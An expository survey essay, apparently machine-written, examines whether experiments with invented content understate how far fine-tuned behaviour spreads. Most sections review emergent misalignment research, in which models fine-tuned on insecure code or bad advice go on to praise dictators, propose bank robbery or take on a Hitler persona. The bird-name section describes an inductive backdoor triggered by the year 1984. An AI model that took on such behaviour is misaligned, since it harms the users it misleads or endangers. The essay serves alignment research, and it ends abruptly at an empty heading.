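# Whether prior-free tasks understate broad generalization through a model's existing concepts

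## Fine-tuning that spreads, and experiments with invented content

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically conversations between a user and an assistant. Much safety training is fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant, say, declines to help with a poisoning or admits that it doesn't know something. Nobody can write an example for every situation, so developers rely on spread, which is when a fine-tuned behaviour, or a related one, appears in domains that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

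How far a behaviour spreads may depend on what the model had already learned. A model's pretraining prior is the set of expectations and associations it brings from pretraining to any later training. Personas are an important part of this prior. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "helpful assistant" or "reckless adviser". In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why pretraining would produce personas. A model needs some internal representation of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches accurately, and it needs to represent what each character wants to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job. On their account, fine-tuning mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. They are unsure how complete this account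 is.

Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning alone can teach often try to exclude the model's prior by inventing words, rules or beliefs that pretraining cannot have covered. A result about insecure code raises the concern that such experiments might underestimate how far the effects of fine-tuning spread.

### The insecure-code result

Jan Betley and colleagues released a preprint in February 2025 that became *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They named the effect emergent misalignment: broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Their dataset held 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. They removed the comments, inspected the variable names and filtered out anything that mentioned security, so that each example looked like an ordinary request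 with a quietly vulnerable reply. (The word "payload" survived five times, inside function calls.)

They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this data and then asked it about other things, such as how to make a quick buck. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second model gave every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored low on alignment and reasonably well on coherence, which kept garbled text out of the count.

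The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the original team had preregistered. The second figure is the better guide to how often the behaviour occurs on questions that weren't chosen to elicit it, though people tend to quote the first. Betley and colleagues told their referees that the existence of the effect mattered more to them than the exact rate, and that GPT-4.1, a later model, gave much higher rates on the same 48 questions.

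Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the vulnerable code and changed only the user's request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a benign reason, such as a computer security class. Fine-tuning on this version produced little of the broad misalignment seen in the first run. This is a matched control, a second fine-tuning run that shares prompts, domain and format with the first as far as possible and differs only in the property being tested. Here that property is what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. The code alone can't explain the broad misalignment in the first run, because both runs used the same code.

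Marks and colleagues explain this result by arguing that slipping a vulnerability into a stranger's program is evidence of malice or incompetence, while supplying one on request is evidence of following instructions. One of the referees suggested instead that the educational prompts act as a strong benign cue that overrides whatever the model would otherwise have generalized, without any inference about motives. In reply, Betley and colleagues pointed to later experiments on other kinds of harmful data. Those experiments show that the effect is not limited to code, but they do little to decide between the two explanations of the control.

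The control also seems fragile in smaller models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected order. The expected order did appear in a finer measurement, in which the first training update on the insecure code moved the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the educational version.

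### Bad advice in plain English

Insecure code was awkward to study because even the open model where it worked best, a coding version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the code with three sets of harmful advice on medicine, risky finance and extreme sports, keeping the format of an innocent question with a harmful answer. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then gave misaligned answers between 18 and 39% of the time, with fewer than 1% incoherent.

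Turner, Soligo and colleagues ran the datasets on nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and every model showed the effect with every dataset. Rates rose weakly with size, and Gemma models were harder to misalign. They also checked whether the models were just bringing up their training topic in every conversation, and mostly they weren't. For example, 90% of the misaligned answers from the extreme-sports model had nothing to do with sport. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, worked with a larger model, a misaligned version of Qwen3-235B.

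In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated right and wrong answers in eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one domain made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on right answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be a loss of safety training.

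A commenter under the *Model Organisms* post argued that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a short step, since both are advice in English, and that going from unsafe code to bad relationship advice is a longer step and much harder to bring about. They noted that GPT-4o's rate on the 48 registered questions was 5.7%, close to the 5.2% of a comparison model fine-tuned only to comply with harmful requests. The researchers replied that by "domain" they meant subject matter, and that the jump from the wrong vitamin to advice about murdering a husband seemed large enough to them. The disagreement is partly about words, but the commenter has a point. "Spread across domains" can mean a change of topic or a change in the kind of task, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

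### An invented religion

A prior-free task is a training task built from invented content, meant to keep the model from relying on pretraining. In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) investigated whether a model that learns to assert moral beliefs will also refuse requests that violate them. Ordinary moral beliefs were unsuitable for this test because pretraining text already contains many examples of chatbots refusing to help with bombs, so a refusal after fine-tuning might have come from that text.

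1a3orn invented Gramenism, a religion that worships an Eternal Blade whose life runs through all grasses and condemns monoculture, including single-grain bread and uniform lawns. A base model with 12 billion parameters learned the faith from about 6,000 questions and answers, none of which showed a refusal on Gramenist grounds. The rest of the training data was ordinary chatbot answers and some refusals for non-moral reasons, such as gibberish questions. Afterwards, the model refused about 60% of requests that a Gramenist ought to refuse, including one for help planting a monoculture lawn. 1a3orn calls the result preliminary, but inventing the religion ensured that the model had no existing text about Gramenists to copy.

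### The objection

Put the insecure-code result next to the invented religion and an objection suggests itself.

1. Safety training spreads across domains largely through concepts that the model already holds, such as helpfulness or an assistant persona.
2. Invented content has no such concepts attached to it.
3. So experiments on invented content miss the spread that safety training would produce, or understate it.

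*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises a related caution about using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for broader fine-tuning such as chat training. This differs from the objection above, which is about invented content, because a narrow dataset can contain only familiar content.

One explanation for the spread is that it runs through concepts the model already has. Wang and colleagues found directions in GPT-4o's internal activations that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers a related rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. The idea also covers harmless cases.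 In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned models on 19th-century bird names that have since fallen out of use. When asked how many states the US has, the models answered 38, which is easy to explain by a concept of the 19th century and hard to explain by damage to safety training.

Other researchers think the persona explanation is overstated. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations before any harmful fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, answers to nearer prompts tended to be more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The pattern did not appear when they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, and they conclude that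 emergent misalignment is not a switch of persona. Rewriting advice data as code, and code data as advice, while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

This evidence weakens the persona version of the claim more than the general one. The distances come from the model's own representations, which were largely built by pretraining. A model that spreads a behaviour to whatever it represents as similar is still relying on its prior, even if it isn't relying on a villain persona. The evidence does cast doubt on the idea that a behaviour spreads everywhere once fine-tuning engages a concept.

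In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features back to pretraining documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. So having the right concept in the training text isn't enough by itself to cause it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that emergent misalignment may be confounded with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on new data. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning partly degrades a model's ability to keep personas apart.

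Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful fine-tuning, while the objection is about safety training. Applying the evidence to safety training is an inference, though a few results make it plausible. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and brought its misalignment score back to 0% with only 120 examples of secure code. Good behaviour can therefore spread from a narrow dataset too, at least back to where the model started. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports preliminary results from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, in which values that the researchers put into the pretraining data shaped behaviour in safety scenarios that later training never covered.

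The claim that invented content arrives with no concepts attached looks weaker. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers trained only the internal representation of a new word, to stand for a pattern in some data. The models could then describe the word's meaning in English, which suggests that the word was connected to other things they had learned. Gramenism is also connected to existing concepts. It has a catechism, a trinity and a list of forbidden foods, and any model trained on text about religions can draw on what it learned about those. Some of the refusals cited "harmful or misleading information", a reason that, as 1a3orn points out, appeared nowhere in the refusals used for training. It presumably came from pretraining.

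Even if both premises hold, invented content would miss spread altogether only if existing concepts were the only route for it. If they merely added to other routes, invented content would understate spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) give good reason to drop the stronger claim. They pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two acceptable kinds of answer (for instance, the last step of a sequence or the first), neither safer or more correct than the other. They fine-tuned the model to give one kind everywhere, then the other kind in a single domain and task. The model also gave the other kind in other domains, mostly on the same task.

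That invented world had no villains or helpful assistants. But the model had practised the first kind of answer in every domain before the narrow fine-tuning began, and it may have formed a general distinction between the two kinds along the way, which would be a sort of concept of its own. Earlier learning did matter, since the unwanted answers spread further on tasks the model had already learned well.

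## How prior-free tasks are built and what they leave out

1a3orn invented Gramenism because a fine-tuned model's refusal to help with a bomb might come from chatbot conversations in its pretraining data. Models pick up other habits from those conversations too. For example, some falsely claim that OpenAI trained them.

Models refuse some harmful requests even before any chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models derived from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Old chatbot transcripts probably don't fully explain this, because one of the base models, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. Its refusals were short and blunt, though, and often said in effect that it didn't understand or didn't know how. A commenter on the post described a similar test of Pythia,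 a model pretrained on a public collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. So models can apparently also learn to refuse from ordinary writing about assistants.

Subtracting this influence afterwards is hard because outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on. Commenters on the same post noted that the pretraining data for Qwen2 included text generated by earlier Qwen models, and that Google had filtered unsafe material out of the data for Gemma 2. Researchers must therefore either control the pretraining, which is expensive, or invent the content.

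### Invented words in simple sentences

The most direct method is to make up words. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), Matelsky, Ungar and Kording joined random syllables into pronounceable words and put them into templates to make sentences such as "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev". They repeated each experiment with ten different draws of words, in case a word happened to suggest something real.

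They fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one training item at a time, so that each item produced its own slightly altered model. Then they measured the effect of that item on every other statement:

influence = loss on the other statement after training − loss on it before training

Loss here is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each piece of the text, so a drop means the statement has become more likely. If the model had combined the two sentences, it should have given "a klarbu has a greev" a higher probability than before. The probabilities of that statement and of "a klarbu does not have a greev" barely changed. When separate training items stated that A is bigger than B and that B is bigger than C, using invented names for the letters, the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as the correct conclusion, "A is bigger than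 C". It did better when the same statements appeared in its prompt.

Nobody had written about klarbus, so a correct conclusion would have been good evidence of inference from the training sentences. The failure is harder to interpret because each model was trained very little, with a single pass over a single item at a very low learning rate. Matelsky and colleagues conclude that popular models can't generalize in the way they appear to, but this result seems like weak support for such a broad claim.

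Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used more training in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for 200 to 1,000 steps on datasets of invented facts. One dataset held a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples with varying opening words. They then tested whether the model preferred "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the opposite. Before fine-tuning, the model scored near chance, which is good evidence that it couldn't get the answer from its pretraining or from the wording of the test. This check is easy to run, and the bomb refusal would fail it because the model would score above chance before any fine-tuning.

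Their most elaborate dataset started from a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties. They replaced every noun, adjective and verb with a nonsense word, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The model trained on 2,200 short articles that described the hierarchy in these words. The tests covered rephrased facts, reversed facts, simple deductions (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony) and categories for which the training articles gave only the parent category. The wrong answers were properties that were true of something else in the dataset, so the model couldn't succeed just by noticing which words tended to occur together.

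Putting the articles in the prompt generally led to better generalization than fine-tuning on them, though the last kind of test stayed difficult either way. Fine-tuning worked better on connected facts than on isolated ones. Models fine-tuned on a separate set of one-sentence facts about fictional celebrities showed almost no ability to reverse them, but models fine-tuned on the disguised hierarchy showed some. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring facts gave the models another way to reach the reversed fact. Models may therefore generalize poorly from an invented task because its facts are isolated, and an experimenter could fix that without adding any familiar concept.

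### Fictional facts in measured doses

Other experiments use ordinary English and invent only the things described. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write passages about fictional but realistic subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars and the reforms of its leader, Zorgon. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and inserted the passages into the normal training text. Depending on the experiment, the model was trained on a passage once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in paraphrase.

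The tests were 1,800 sentences with the ending left for the model to predict. Some repeated a sentence from a passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several sentences. Right after each exposure, the probability of the correct endings jumped, and then it sank as ordinary training went on. The jump was largest for the verbatim sentences and smallest for those that required combination. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting as the share of the gain that was still there after a given number of steps:

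share retained = (score now − score before the first exposure) ÷ (peak score after the last exposure − score before the first exposure)

This share fell according to a power law. Ten identical copies of a passage produced a larger gain at first than ten paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and by the end the two gains were about equal.

The larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, gained more from each exposure to a new fact than the one with 1 billion. But a version pretrained on about 1.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words) learned a new fact no more readily than one pretrained on 170 billion. This is weak evidence against the view that a richer stock of concepts makes all new learning easier, because the version trained on 170 billion tokens presumably already had common concepts such as government, and learning a fact is different from generalizing a behaviour.

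Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled the dose even more tightly. They wrote 2,048 facts about made-up entities, for example that Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and pretrained bilingual models from scratch. Each group of 128 facts had its own pair of exposure counts, chosen from 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 in each language. Models that had never met the facts scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about them. For the rest, Gaber and colleagues fitted a simple equation:

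accuracy in language A = a + b × (exposures in A) + c × (exposures in B)

The ratio c/b is the value of reading a fact in the other language relative to reading it in the test language. For English and Arabic, it was 0.9% in a 360-million-parameter model and 5.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody could measure this with real facts, because nobody can count how often a real fact appears in each language of an enormous bilingual collection.

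Differences in grammar, script and culture seem likely to explain why knowledge transfers poorly between languages, so Gaber and colleagues removed them all by training a model on two copies of English that differed only in the code numbers standing for each token. The value of reading a fact in the other copy was still effectively zero (the estimate was slightly negative), but it rose to 82.7% when they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of its internal representation. A model can therefore transfer almost no knowledge between two bodies of text with exactly the same structure if it never links their representations. It is very uncertain whether behaviours work like facts in this respect. If they do, broad generalization requires both a relevant concept in the model and fine-tuning data that connects with it.

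### Pretraining on synthetic data

The strictest designs use no natural text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on artificial biographies. Each fictional person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, employer and university subject, which the biographies stated in sentences drawn from a pool of templates. For each person, the researchers held back some templates for testing, so the model couldn't score well by memorizing the wording.

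The researchers could also calculate exactly how well a model would do if it knew how common each answer was but nothing about any individual. Any performance above this baseline had to come from knowledge of particular people. The model reached the baseline quickly, stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only then began to learn facts about individuals. Later fine-tuning on new people rapidly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones. Because the researchers had written everything the model knew, they could tell this damage apart from gaps that were there from the start, which is hard to do in an ordinary model.

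Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, went further and reduced each fact to three symbols, for the subject, the relation and the answer. Some subjects appeared much more often than others during pretraining. Fine-tuning then introduced a new symbol to stand for the question format. All the fine-tuning facts were true and had already appeared in pretraining, yet fine-tuning on the most common ones gave about 10% better accuracy on held-out questions than fine-tuning on the rarest. They argue that when a model has only a weak memory of a fact, fine-tuning on it teaches the model to ignore the subject and give a generic answer, such as "actor" for any question about an occupation. This habit then overrides facts that the model did learn.

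The same pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on real questions, with gaps of 4 to 7% on three question sets. This is some evidence that results from three-symbol worlds can carry over to ordinary models. The pattern also gives the objection some support, because invented content is even less familiar than the rarest facts, so fine-tuning on it might teach a cruder lesson than fine-tuning on familiar content. This is an extrapolation, because Ghosal and colleagues deliberately excluded entirely new facts from their experiment.

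In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) combined the two approaches. They pretrained 68-million-parameter models on simple children's stories, plus text about two invented categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. They varied how the added text expressed the link between each category and its trait. One model was trained on flat statements of the rule, another on exceptions, another on circumstances that strengthen or weaken the rule, and so on. The model trained on flat statements kept the link in 90% of comparisons when the test added an irrelevant detail. But a detail that should have strengthened the link did so only 3% of the time, compared with 62% for the model trained on circumstances. A mixture of all the types of text scored best overall, but only narrowly, at 0.51 against 0.47 for flat statements.

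Mun and colleagues had first looked for such effects in twelve existing open models, by correlating features of the pretraining text with what the models had learned about real categories. The correlations were weak, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Real text varies in too many ways at once for this kind of analysis to settle much, which is a good reason to invent content.

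### What invention removes

All of these designs are meant to rule out prior knowledge of the answer, but some rule out much more.

Suppose a training example shows the assistant declining to explain how to put arsenic in someone's tea. We could replace "arsenic" with a made-up word, "torvane", and state elsewhere in the data that torvane is a deadly poison. The model can't have read this refusal before, and it has no associations with the new word from detective novels, but the request is still plainly for help with murder. If we then delete the statement about poison and disguise the rest of the request, so that the assistant declines whenever a user asks how to "bren a torvane", the rule becomes arbitrary. It would be very surprising if a model generalized from this rule to refusing to help forge a prescription.

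The first change removed knowledge of the answer and the word's associations. The second removed the example's membership in a wider concept, here "harmful". Only the second change matters much for the objection, because the proposed generalization goes from the training example to the concept and then to other domains. A model can generalize this way without having seen the answer before. It also doesn't need the word's old associations, as long as something else in the data makes clear that the concept applies.

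The designs differ a great deal on this point.

| Invented content | Knowledge of the answer | Associations of the words | Membership in a wider concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarbus and pimjons | Gone | Gone | Gone, apart from bare relations such as "is a" |
| Femp and glon | Gone | Gone for the nouns | Partly there, through words such as "dangerous" |
| The disguised animal hierarchy | Gone | Gone | Gone, though the hierarchy keeps its shape |
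| The government of Mars | Gone | Mostly there | There |
| Cultramive and its bicycles | Gone | There, except for the name | There |
| Artificial biographies, no natural text | None at the start | None at the start | Only what the biographies teach |
| Valins and pezzdens | Gone | Gone for the category names | There, through "poor" and "fast" |

When a prior-free task hides which familiar concepts its items belong to, this is usually a side effect. Lampinen and colleagues replaced every noun, adjective and verb to keep pretraining knowledge out of the test, which is a good reason. But once "warm-blooded" has become "rony", the model has little evidence that rony things resemble anything it has met before. Chang and colleagues also used facts that the model couldn't have read, but they kept the words "government", "reform" and "leadership". Invented facts can therefore still involve familiar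 concepts, and the objection applies fully only to designs that remove them.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) concerns category-based property induction, in which people who learn that one kind of thing has a novel property expect it more in closely related kinds than in distant ones. The property can be completely new because the familiar category determines how far it should extend. With real entities, researchers can't control which entities and properties a model has already seen together, and they don't fully control the correct taxonomy. In the paper's experiments, a model whose training gave it only a hidden taxonomy could make such inferences about new material in its prompt.

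This somewhat weakens the claim that invented content must generalize narrowly, since an experimenter can apparently supply the categories as well as the facts. The evidence is limited, though, because a taxonomy of entities is very different from a concept such as "harmful", and because the models made those inferences from information in the prompt. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested also generalized better from information in the prompt than they did after fine-tuning.

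Researchers can also keep the familiar concepts and control what the model reads about them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems, to find out how this text affects the "alignment prior". This is the paper's term for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. A model in this experiment can still have ordinary ideas of help and harm, which a model trained only on artificial biographies can't. But the control is looser, because nobody has counted what the rest of the training text implies about helpful or harmful people. Pretraining models this large is also expensive, and Mun and colleagues kept their own model to 68 million parameters because they couldn't afford the computing for a larger one.

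## Why an existing concept favours broad spread

Fine-tuning data rarely determines how broadly a behaviour should apply. If every example shows bad advice about medicine, then "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" fit the data equally well. Which one the model learns then depends on the model itself and the training procedure. The objection to invented content assumes that an existing concept makes the broad behaviour more likely.

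### Old names for birds

In the bird-name experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, the model could have learned to speak as if in the 19th century or to use old names only for birds. Both behaviours give the same answers to the training questions. The model learned the first and, according to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

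Bayes' rule offers one explanation. Applied to the two descriptions of the speaker, it gives:

odds of broad to narrow after training = odds before training × (probability of the data if broad ÷ probability of the data if narrow)

Both descriptions predict the old bird names about equally well, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change from what they were after pretraining. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post suggested that pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers and nobody who sounds like one only when naming birds. "Nobody" is probably too strong, since a modern historian of ornithology might well use an old name, but such people must be much rarer in the text than 19th-century writers.

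The same abstract describes a dataset of 90 harmless attributes that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Fine-tuning on it led the model to adopt a Hitler persona and become broadly misaligned. The model should be more likely to use an existing concept here than with the birds, because a single familiar person accounts for all 90 attributes, which it would otherwise have to learn as unrelated facts.

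Existing concepts can also bring in behaviour absent from the training examples. The researchers trained another model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator from the first film. This result should worry anyone who hopes that safety training will spread through existing concepts, because the concept brought in the opposite of the trained behaviour.

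In these cases, fine-tuning may have taught the models very little and mostly changed which of their existing ways of behaving they expressed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this can happen, using deliberately simple and artificial constructions. It doesn't establish that the bird-name model worked this way, but such a mechanism would explain how training on a dataset about birds could change what the model said about telegraphs.

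*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) provides some evidence from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It reproduced a related effect in Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained the model only to name a city for a given number, for example Danzig (the German name for Gdańsk) for 91. The model then expressed German nationalism unprompted and brought up the imperial and Nazi eras, though the training data contained no nationalist text. This result comes from one model and a different dataset from the birds. The researchers wanted models with a known hidden behaviour for another experiment, so they checked that the effect was present but didn't measure how often such datasets produce it.

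### A calculation with two features

Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small changes to a model's weights, each of which reduces the error on the training examples. It doesn't explicitly compare descriptions of a speaker, but a small calculation with made-up numbers shows how it can still favour the broad solution.

Suppose the only training examples are medical questions, and the model should learn to produce an output of 1, which stands for fully harmful advice. Two features of the question are active. One represents a concept that also applies in other domains, such as "someone is relying on this advice", and has strength s. The other represents medicine and has strength 1. Fine-tuning adds a weight a to the shared feature and a weight b to the medical one, both starting at 0. To fit the examples, the weights must satisfy:

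s × a + 1 × b = 1

Many pairs of weights do. The purely narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 1. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, a² + b², is:

a = s ÷ (s² + 1) and b = 1 ÷ (s² + 1)

Now ask the model about a loan. The medical feature is off and the shared feature is still on at strength s, so the output is:

s × a = s² ÷ (s² + 1)

This comes to 0.90 for s = 3, 0.50 for s = 1 and 0 for s = 0, so most of the behaviour spreads to loans when the shared concept is strong, and none does without one. The objection treats a prior-free task as the case where s = 0.

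Gradient descent reaches this result without an explicit penalty on large weights. It changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so at every step a grows s times as fast as b, and the two weights arrive at exactly this pair. For s = 3, the broad solution's sum of squares is 0.1, compared with 1 for the purely narrow solution, because a strong feature needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

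The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The output is a weighted sum of the features, and the features don't change during fine-tuning. In a real network they do.
- The loan question evokes the shared concept as strongly as the medical questions did. If it evoked the concept at strength 1 instead of 3, the output would be 0.30 instead of 0.90.
- The training data contains no examples from other domains. Adding loan questions with good answers would force a to 0 and b to 1, and the spread would vanish.
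- Training finds the smallest weights. Developers often use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales its steps so that different weights tend to move at similar rates. If a and b moved at exactly the same rate, the output for s = 3 would be 0.75.

So the exact numbers mean little. The more robust point is that, when nothing in the data counteracts it, training relies most on features that are already strong.

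### Forcing the narrow solution

The calculation implies that a narrow solution exists but costs more. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested this on language models. To get a model that was harmful only in the training domain, they had to add a second term to the training loss, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

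KL(P, Q) = sum over all possible outputs of P × log(P ÷ Q)

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A KL term in fine-tuning usually compares the new model's predictions with the original model's, so it can keep behaviour close to the original outside the harmful domain while the harmful examples change behaviour inside it. The loan questions with good answers would have a similar effect in the calculation.

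With this term, the models could learn the narrow solution. Soligo and colleagues found one direction in the model's activations that represents this solution and another that represents general misalignment. The general direction had a lower loss, held up better when they perturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

Of these three differences, the lower loss is the least surprising, because adding a penalty can't improve the best possible fit to the harmful examples and will often worsen it. Robustness matters because training is noisy, and a solution that tolerates small changes is easier to find and keep. The influence on pretraining text is the closest to evidence for the objection. If a direction strongly affects how the model predicts ordinary text, the model was presumably already using something like it before fine-tuning, as one would expect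 of an existing concept.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a different way of searching for the narrow solution. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, using different learning-rate schedules. A run that found the narrow solution would have fitted the training data as well as the others and stayed better aligned elsewhere, but no run clearly did. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended up at the same solution, so this is evidence that the narrow one is hard to find by chance, but not much evidence about how many such solutions exist.

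*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about how stable these effects are. Narrow fine-tuning again produced misalignment, but the misalignment was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost at once, but most of that apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers corrected for length, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

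Soligo and colleagues showed that training favours the broad solution when the model has a concept of general misalignment. The objection also needs evidence that training stops favouring it when the concept is weakened or removed, which they didn't test. In the calculation, they compared two solutions at a large s, while the objection is about what happens when s falls to 0.

### When a local change can't stay local

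*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves a more general version of the two-feature result. It defines spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on another set of inputs, and derives a minimum for it.

For any input, one can list how much the output would change if each parameter moved slightly. The lists for the fine-tuning examples define a set of directions in which gradient descent can move the parameters, at least while the total movement stays small. Awasthi and colleagues call this set the fine-tuning tangent space. The question is whether moving in those directions also changes outputs elsewhere. Their measure of this, the tangent-space overlap γ, is a lower bound on the typical change in outputs elsewhere when the parameters move by one unit in any of those directions. Leaving out a scaling factor, the theorem is:

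spillover ≥ constant × (γ × E ÷ σ)²

Here E is the size of the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples, so it reflects how much the model has to learn. σ is the most that one unit of parameter movement can change the outputs for those examples. If γ is well above zero, the model can't fit the new examples without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

In the medical example, gradient descent can move the two weights in only one direction, in which weight a grows s times as fast as weight b. One unit of movement in that direction changes the loan output by s² ÷ √(s² + 1), which is γ, and the medical output by √(s² + 1), which is σ. The initial error E is 1, so γ × E ÷ σ is s² ÷ (s² + 1), which equals the output on the loan question. The shared concept matters because it makes the overlap large.

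Awasthi and colleagues show that keeping the parameters close to where they started doesn't necessarily prevent spillover, because a penalty on movement doesn't necessarily change the directions of movement. They tested this in small models, including one with a single attention layer, trained on random vectors from two populations, A and B. They changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured the spillover as the change on B. Spillover rose with the number of directions A and B shared. The penalty made the parameters move much less, but a lot of spillover remained when the overlap was large.

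Language models seem to behave similarly. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often an unsafe persona appears inside and outside the training domain. This relationship stayed largely the same when fine-tuning used weight decay, which keeps weights small, or LoRA, which restricts the update to a simple form with few adjustable numbers. This fits the two-feature calculation, where weight decay shrinks a and b by the same proportion, so the loan output stays at 90% of the medical output for s = 3. However, training only early layers generally produced more spread than training only late ones.

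The theorem is narrower than its title might suggest, because it assumes a squared-error loss, small parameter movements and few fine-tuning examples. The guarantee weakens as examples are added, since γ depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere. The insecure-code dataset had 6,000 examples. The theorem also counts any change as spillover, so an improvement in a model's loan advice would count as much as a change to dangerous advice. Awasthi and colleagues call their account a plausible explanation of emergent misalignment and weird generalization, and note that it still needs a detailed test in real language models.

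Their experiments are also evidence against part of the objection. The small models had no concept of harm, helpfulness or the 19th century, only random vectors that shared some directions, yet the fine-tuning still generalized beyond its training examples. Replacing familiar words with invented ones removes one source of overlap, but γ doesn't necessarily fall to zero.

### Distance from the training data

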